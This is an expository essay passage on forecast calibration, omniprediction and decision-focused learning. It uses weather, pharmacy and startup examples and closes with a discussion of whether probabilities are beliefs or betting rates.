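No real forecaster is perfectly calibrated, so it matters how much small errors harm decisions. One measure is the calibration decision loss, the most that anyone with payoffs between 0 and 1 could lose on average by taking the forecasts at face value instead of correcting them. Gopalan and Hu give two examples in which errors of the same size cause very different losses.

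If a forecaster always announces 50% for something that happens 55% of the time, a person guessing the outcome may always guess the less likely one, and so be right 45% of the time instead of 55%. If the forecasts are instead spread evenly from 5% to 100% and each is 5 percentage points too high, they mislead her only when they fall just above 50%, the threshold at which she changes her guess. Her accuracy then drops by less than 0.3 percentage points on average. Rounding a probability to a convenient number is therefore often harmless, unless many forecasts fall near the same threshold.

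Gopalan and colleagues show that no finite number of observations is enough to estimate the calibration decision loss in general. Estimating it becomes possible if corrections must keep the forecasts in order, so that a higher forecast never ends up below a lower one. One common method that does this, pool adjacent violators, finds cases where it rained less often after a higher forecast than after a lower one, and replaces both forecasts with the frequency of rain in the two groups combined. In the Weather Channel's summer forecasts, for example, it rained after 86% of the 70% forecasts but only 84% of the 90% forecasts. Applied to these two groups, the method would replace both forecasts with about 85%. Gopalan and colleagues prove that one such correction can serve every user nearly as well as the best order-preserving correction designed for that user alone.

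Decision calibration is weaker than full calibration. It requires only that forecasts be right on average over the days on which a person would take each action. Suppose a forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain on 50 days and a 50% chance on another 50, and it rains on 25 of the first group and 15 of the second. Someone who carries an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 25% carries one on all 100 days. The average forecast is 40% and it rains on 40% of the days, so the forecasts are decision-calibrated for her. They aren't for a host who moves his party indoors whenever the forecast is at least 40%, because he moves it on the days when it rains 30% of the time and stays outside on the days when it rains 50% of the time.

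*Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) proves that a decision-maker who knows only that forecasts are decision-calibrated for her gets the best worst-case result by taking them at face value. A forecaster can make forecasts decision-calibrated for many people at once, but ordinary training may not achieve even decision calibration. In an experiment with small neural networks on two datasets, the paper compared taking predictions at face value with a more cautious rule that allowed for the errors that training on squared error can leave. The cautious rule did better when the data changed in ways that preserved the guarantees from training, and only slightly worse when the data didn't change.

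*U-Calibration* (2023) lowers the standard in another way, by comparing each person's results with those she would have had from the best single forecast, repeated every day. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a forecaster announces 50.001% before each wet day and 49.999% before each dry one. These forecasts are badly miscalibrated, because rain always follows the first and never the second. But nobody who takes them at face value does worse than with a constant forecast of 50%. The calibration decision loss is stricter. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) explains that this loss compares her results with what she could have achieved if she had known how often rain followed each forecast. Anyone who knew that could do much better here.

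The lower standard is easier to meet. Over T forecasts, older methods that aim for calibration can keep everyone's total shortfall to roughly T<sup>2/3</sup>, while *U-Calibration* achieves T<sup>1/2</sup>. For a million forecasts, ignoring constant factors, these totals are 10,000 and 1,000. Gopalan and Hu report that with a newer method, even the total calibration decision loss grows only slightly faster than T<sup>1/2</sup>, so the stricter standard is no longer much harder to meet.

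### One predictor for many users

Omniprediction extends the guarantee to forecasters who can't realistically find the accurate probabilities. It starts from a benchmark, such as all simple formulas for making decisions from cloud cover and air pressure. An omnipredictor is a single predictor that lets each person do about as well as the best formula in the benchmark for her own losses. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) notes that the omnipredictor learns from the data only once, and people then convert its output to suit their decisions.

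The original method used multicalibration, which requires forecasts to be calibrated within each of many groups, such as patients with a particular medical history. Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, prove that multicalibration is strictly harder than omniprediction and so takes more data than necessary, and they give a more direct method. *Panprediction* (2025) uses another substitute that is less demanding, step calibration, which requires forecasts to be right on average over all cases below each possible cut-off.

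*Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (2026) describes methods that now cover any finite collection of bounded losses. The total shortfall grows roughly with the square root of the number of forecasts, and very slowly with the number of losses. With a benchmark of 1,000 formulas, going from 1,000 losses to a million raises the main term of the bound by only about 22%. Predicting more than two outcomes is much harder. *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores* (2026) cites a method that needs roughly (1/ε)<sup>K+1</sup> examples, where ε is the permitted error and K reflects the number of outcomes. When ε is 0.1, the method needs roughly 10,000 examples for K = 3 and 100 billion for K = 10.

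*Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* proves that an omnipredictor doesn't have to be accurate even on average. Suppose half of all days are certain to be wet and the other half certain to be dry, and the benchmark contains only constant forecasts. Announcing 50% every day meets the standard. If the forecaster instead announces 100% before the wet days and 50% before the dry ones, nobody does worse, so the forecasts still meet the standard. Yet the average forecast is now 75%, and it rains only half the time. But the forecaster made the average wrong by moving some forecasts closer to the truth, which is the opposite of what the founder did with her 10%.

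All these methods estimate probabilities and leave the utilities to the people who use them, so they support learning the two separately.

### Training for one decision

According to *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025), a common practice is to choose a prediction method for its accuracy and set decision thresholds afterwards. The tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) describes the alternative of training the model on the quality of the decisions it leads to.

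One version, Elmachtoub and Grigas's "smart predict, then optimize", scores a prediction by how much worse the resulting decision is than the best one. Suppose two routes to work really take 10 and 11 minutes. Predictions of 20 and 30 minutes score zero, despite being far off, because they lead to the faster route. Predictions of 10.6 and 10.5 minutes are each about half a minute off but score 1, because they lead to the slower route. A tiny change in a prediction can switch the route and make the score jump. This makes the score difficult to train on, so Elmachtoub and Grigas use an easier substitute.

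This kind of training can lead to better decisions than training for accuracy when a model is too simple to fit the true probabilities. Suppose mornings are clear, hazy or dark equally often, with chances of rain of 10%, 15% and 80%. A bounded reasoner uses a straight line, so her forecast has to rise by the same amount from clear to hazy as from hazy to dark. The most accurate line, measured by squared error, gives 0%, 35% and 70%. If she takes her umbrella whenever the forecast is above 25%, she takes it on hazy mornings and loses an average of 0.8 each time. A line of 10%, 20% and 30% has more than four times the squared error, but it leads to the right choice every morning.

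The wrong probabilities here are useful, and a learner could find them by training on her losses. This contradicts the claim that nobody knows a better method than learning each part separately. It doesn't contradict the calibration guarantee, because the more accurate line isn't calibrated. Only 15% of mornings with a 35% forecast are wet. She could also correct that line by replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on mornings with that forecast, but this wouldn't be enough if her model gave the same forecast to mornings with different chances of rain.

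*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of using data to make a decision. If the model is correctly specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters matches the truth, and there is enough data, the best method is to fit the model for accuracy and then choose the decision. The second best is to fit the model to minimize the loss from the resulting decisions, and the worst is to pick the decision that would have had the lowest loss in the past. A higher-ranked method is less likely to exceed a loss of any given size. The order reverses if the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the truth.

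Suppose a pharmacist orders medicine every week, and being one dose short is 99 times as bad as having one left over. She should order the amount that demand exceeds in one week out of a hundred. If demand follows a bell curve, she can estimate the curve's centre and width from past weeks and calculate the order. She could instead choose the order that would have worked best in those weeks, but she would need almost four times as much data to do equally well. This is because the second method depends heavily on the few weeks with extreme demand.

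Now suppose demand is strongly skewed, following an exponential distribution with an average of 100 doses. The bell curve that best fits its average and spread leads her to order 333 doses when she should order 461. She runs short in 3.6% of weeks instead of 1%, and her costs are 28% higher than necessary. More data can't correct this. If she instead chooses the curve whose orders cost the least, she orders close to 461 doses.

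Elmachtoub and colleagues found the predicted ranking in simulated ordering and investment problems, and similar trends in smaller samples. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025) add in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* that accuracy can still be the better target when a model is only slightly wrong. According to *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (2025), the reversed order applies when the model's error is large compared with the noise in the data. A reasoner with a roughly correct model and few observations may therefore do best by aiming for accuracy.

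### When the decision changes

A model trained for one decision can fail badly at another. The line of 10%, 20% and 30% was ideal for the umbrella decision, but a host with a threshold of 50% who relies on it will leave his party outside on dark mornings. On those mornings the chance of rain is 80%, so he loses 2.4 on average. The more accurate line of 0%, 35% and 70% would lead him to the right choice every time.

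The pharmacist's training also leaves most of the curve undetermined. A bell curve with a centre of 100 and a standard deviation of 155 leads to an order of 461, and so does one with a centre of 300 and a standard deviation of 69. Past costs can't distinguish them, just as the founder's choices couldn't distinguish 10% from 90%. If shortages became no worse than leftovers, she should order the median demand, which is 69. The two curves would have her order 100 and 300. (The curve fitted for accuracy would also suggest 100, since it has the wrong shape.)

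She can retrain if she has kept her records and knows her new costs. Retraining is reasonable for a pharmacy that places the same order every week, but less so for a founder who makes many different decisions, some of them only once.

*Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) argues that accuracy and good decisions are not inherently at odds. It starts with the adjustment that training on squared error would make and removes the parts of the prediction error that don't affect the decision, which gives the adjustment that training on decisions would make. A flexible enough model could correct those parts too, but a simple model can correct only some errors, and the ones that remain may matter in another decision. These methods also take utilities as given, so they don't help someone who still has to learn hers.

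### If only betting rates exist

Aiming for accurate probabilities makes sense only if a probability can be wrong. De Finetti began his treatise on probability by declaring that it does not exist, meaning that it exists only in people's minds. Nau (2001), in *De Finetti was Right*, goes further and argues that a numerical belief free of attitudes towards money doesn't exist either. In his view, only the rates at which people will bet exist, and these combine belief with how much money is worth in each state. He adds that this causes no problem for statistical inference, decision analysis or economic modelling.

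In Nau's view, a founder who believes 10% and one who believes 90% but fully compensates don't differ in belief, because they bet at the same rates. But a founder who believes 90% and adjusts only the prize from building would pay 90 cents for a ticket worth $1 if she succeeds, and would lose money on average. So a betting rate can be bad even if there is no pure belief behind it.

*Probability as a Guide to Life* (Beebee and Papineau, 1997) describes Betty, who has normal beliefs about coins except that she is 90% confident that each toss will land heads. Her bets are consistent with each other, but she will stake £9 to win £1 on heads, which loses her £4 a toss on average. As an essay in Scientific American points out, no instrument can measure a probability, but people can still test their probabilities against what happens.

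This reply works best when money is worth the same whatever happens. An extra pound is presumably worth as much to Betty after heads as after tails, so her betting rate is also her belief, and the tosses are evidence against both. The investors in the share market had a betting rate of 1/3 for a rise, although a rise had a 60% chance. They had made no mistake, because they needed money more after a fall. Judging whether such a rate is a mistake requires separating the belief from the value of money, which Nau says can't be done. Banks still try, and they can check their real-world probabilities against later losses.

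De Finetti may not have gone as far as Nau. In *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, Berkovitz says that de Finetti thought of bets as a way to measure opinions people already hold. De Finetti worried that attitudes towards money could distort the measurement, a worry that would make no sense if an opinion were just a betting rate. He also required people to form their probabilities by reasoning rigorously from all the available information. By that standard, the founder's 90% is wrong even before any ventures have succeeded or failed, because she chose it for comfort.

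Beebee and Papineau argue that the correct degree of belief is the objective probability relative to what the person knows about the situation. This standard doesn't depend on how people reason. Suppose Alma tosses a fair coin, covers it with her hand, and offers to bet her £2 against your £1 that it isn't heads. The coin has already landed, so in one sense the chance of heads is now either 0 or 1. But 50% is still the right figure to act on, and it gives you an expected gain of 50p from taking the bet. Similarly, market conditions may already determine whether the founder's product can succeed, but 10% can still be correct relative to what she knows.

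They acknowledge that a degree of belief that doesn't match the chances can lead to the right choice in a particular decision. Degrees of belief that match the chances lead to the right choice in every decision, much as true beliefs reliably lead to good results and false ones do so only sometimes. This advantage assumes that utilities stay fixed, since adjusting them to compensate fully for wrong probabilities also gives the right choice every time. Matching the chances is also an easier standard to apply to coins than to startups. The success rate for all new companies may differ from the rate for bicycle companies or for first-time founders, and there may be no reliable rate for a description that includes everything she knows. De Finetti would also have denied that there were any objective chances to match.

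*The Distinction between Inference and Decision* (Lindley, 1977) gives a reason to keep probability separate from utility that doesn't rely on objective chances. Inference combines a person's initial probabilities with the evidence, while deciding also requires a list of options and their utilities. Every decision that depends on the same unknown fact needs the same inference, so it helps to do the inference once and keep the result. Lindley accepts that two people may start from different probabilities and so reach different conclusions from the same evidence, so his argument doesn't show whose probabilities are right.

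The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) shows how people can share a probability and still disagree about what to do with it. In its example, two people both put the chance that a claim is true at 65%. One values a true belief at 2 and a false one at −3, so she should believe the claim if its probability is above 60%, and she does. The other values them at 1 and −2, which gives a threshold of about 67%, so he should suspend judgement, and neither has to change the 65% estimate.

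A betting rate is harder to share than an accurate probability. Before her trial launch, the founder's rate for success was 6.6% instead of 10%, because of the risk to her savings. Suppose a supplier who gives her credit would gain 11 if the product succeeds and lose 1 if it fails. He should give credit if the probability of success is above about 8.3%, so at 10% he should agree. If he used her 6.6%, he would refuse because of the risk to her savings, which doesn't affect his own gains and losses.
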